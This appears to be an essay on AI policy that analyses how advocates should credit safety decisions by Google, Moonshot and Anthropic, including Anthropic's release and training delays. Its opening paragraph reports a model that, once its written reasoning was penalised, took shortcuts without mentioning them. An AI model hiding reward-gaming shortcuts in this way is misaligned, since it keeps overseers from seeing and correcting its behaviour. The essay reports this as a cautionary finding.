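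Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

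Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made a different kind of choice ten days later. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

Whether that counts as restraint depends on what the new model is compared with. Moonshot's previous model scored 33 percent and the new one scored 48 points higher, so it is far better at hacking. The gain would have been 57.5 points without the filtering, and Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible gain. An advocate could accurately say that the filtering made the new model less dangerous, but that it is still more dangerous than the last one.

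Moonshot's filtering gave up some capability, whereas Google mainly risked embarrassment. Google's report can help other developers avoid the same mistake, but outsiders have to rely on Google's account of the training run. Part of Moonshot's claim is easier to check. The company published the model's weights on November 4, so anyone with enough computing power can test how well the finished model hacks, though not how well it would have done without the filtering.

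Publishing the weights also makes the filtering easier to undo, because others can train the model further on the material Moonshot left out. The wider benefit of the filtering may be small anyway. Constantin reports that earlier in October, Anthropic had said another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Advocates who think such models should stay private can credit Moonshot for the filtering and still oppose releasing the weights.

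Neither company received a reward clearly traceable to its decision. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the openly available models on an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That ranking suggests the filtering did not ruin the model, but it is not evidence that customers wanted the filtering. The most recent AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence in June, before either decision, and it did not cover Moonshot, so Moonshot had little prospect of earning a better grade there.

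Advocates could do more to reward candor. Suppose a developer discovers a training mistake that outsiders have a 20 percent chance of finding on their own. If critics would do 20 units of damage whether the developer confessed or got caught, it expects to lose 20 units by confessing and only 4 by keeping quiet. Critics who want disclosure would have to keep the damage from a confession below 4 units or make up the difference with praise. Otherwise, its competitors could reasonably conclude that it should have said nothing. This leniency should cover only the mistake the developer reports and should end if the developer repeats it.

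### A condemnation and a delay

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement does not assess Anthropic's decisions separately. Its signatories declared that the company "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

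Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the statement's signatories rarely agree about AI. They include Tegmark, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views could hardly have agreed on what Anthropic should do differently, and the statement contains no specific demand that the company could meet.

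Although Anthropic's rivals were racing too, the signatories wrote that they had singled it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". It is fair to challenge a misleading claim, especially when the company is about to sell shares. But a rival that behaves just as badly and promises less may escape criticism. Anthropic got the highest grade of the nine companies on the July AI Safety Index, though even the highest-graded company may be unsafe. Critics could apply one standard by publishing the same list of required practices for every developer and separately accusing a company of false advertising where that fits.

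Twelve days later Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back some of its work. Some news reports treated several decisions as one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's release, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general releases with no fixed length. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguished between the decisions. The six-week delay applied to the start of training.

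| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse |
| Initial training of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring |
| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | The first 14 days after training, as an experiment |

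An advocate has to know which of these to praise. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated their effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He used his group's model to estimate that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait attracted less attention, but if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

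These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. But they show why a delay's length is a poor measure of its value. They also gave Anthropic a clear incentive, since Lifland projected that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the automation of AI research by about two months.

Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but said just as plainly that the best course would be to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Few reactions came closer to crediting a decision while opposing the strategy. The mathematician Olle Häggström also wants AI development to stop, but he gave the company almost no credit. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that the inadequacy of a 14-day wait left him nearly speechless. He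 assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would lead to the most dangerous systems. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, so his complaint that the measure is too small is reasonable. But if a company gets the same contempt for waiting 14 days as for not waiting at all, it has no reason to try waiting 60 days.

Anthropic may have given up less than it seems. Amodei wrote that six weeks was "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened. At its $1.5 trillion listing valuation, that rise would be worth about $105 billion. If managers expected investors to welcome the delay, the decision is weak evidence of their commitment to safety.

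The stock's rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks, rumors of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend, and the same essay laid out Amodei's plans for regulation. Managers also could not be sure in advance how the market would react.

Anthropic might have paused releases anyway, because Amodei said that the misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company also had reason to fear another suspension order, since the Commerce Department had ordered it in June to suspend a model within days of its release. The training delay is better evidence of a voluntary decision, because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it, and the government could not suspend a model that did not yet exist.

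Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but not whether it has secretly begun training one or used it for research during the 14 days. CyberScoop reports that the company has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". If they confirm in January that Anthropic kept all these commitments, the case for praise will be much stronger.

Nolan reports that Amodei had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. Changes on that scale probably began before the MisAnthropic Statement, so it is hard to credit them to the statement or to the more than 100 people who protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19. The criticism may have influenced what Amodei announced, and when, more than what he decided. At most, one can say that a year of pressure from staff, former staff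 and outside critics gave him reasons to act.

The delay may also be part of the strategy that critics oppose. The day before the announcement, a writer using the name CA23 argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for safety research, and then finish the race. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If CA23 is right about the plan, a short pause near the frontier is a small trial of it. An opponent can still welcome the pause if it improves safety more than it strengthens the company politically or commercially, but shouldn't treat it as a sign that Anthropic is leaving the race. Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

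### Who should make such decisions

Some critics object to Anthropic getting to choose at all. In September, after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competition makes the risks of AI worse, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He thought people should take Amodei's writing seriously enough "to stop entrusting him with so much power."

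Karpf wrote before the November delay, but his argument applies to it. Amodei decided how long the delay would last and will judge whether his company has made enough progress to end it. If the public comes to trust that judgment, praise for the delay could make a law seem less necessary, as voluntary programs did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Anthropic's delay was a small example of a company doing so without permission. Sacks nevertheless called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the company wanted rules that would serve its own interests. Someone who holds both views can consistently credit Anthropic for the delay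 and oppose the proposed law.

A company acting alone has limited effect, because its rivals may use the time to catch up. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei has indicated that Anthropic will not stand by while competitors pass it. He wants a federal agency to decide when training should pause, which would take the decision away from him and his rivals. An advocate who agrees with Karpf can hold Amodei to that by crediting the delay and, in the same statement, asking for a law under which the next delay would not depend on Anthropic's consent.
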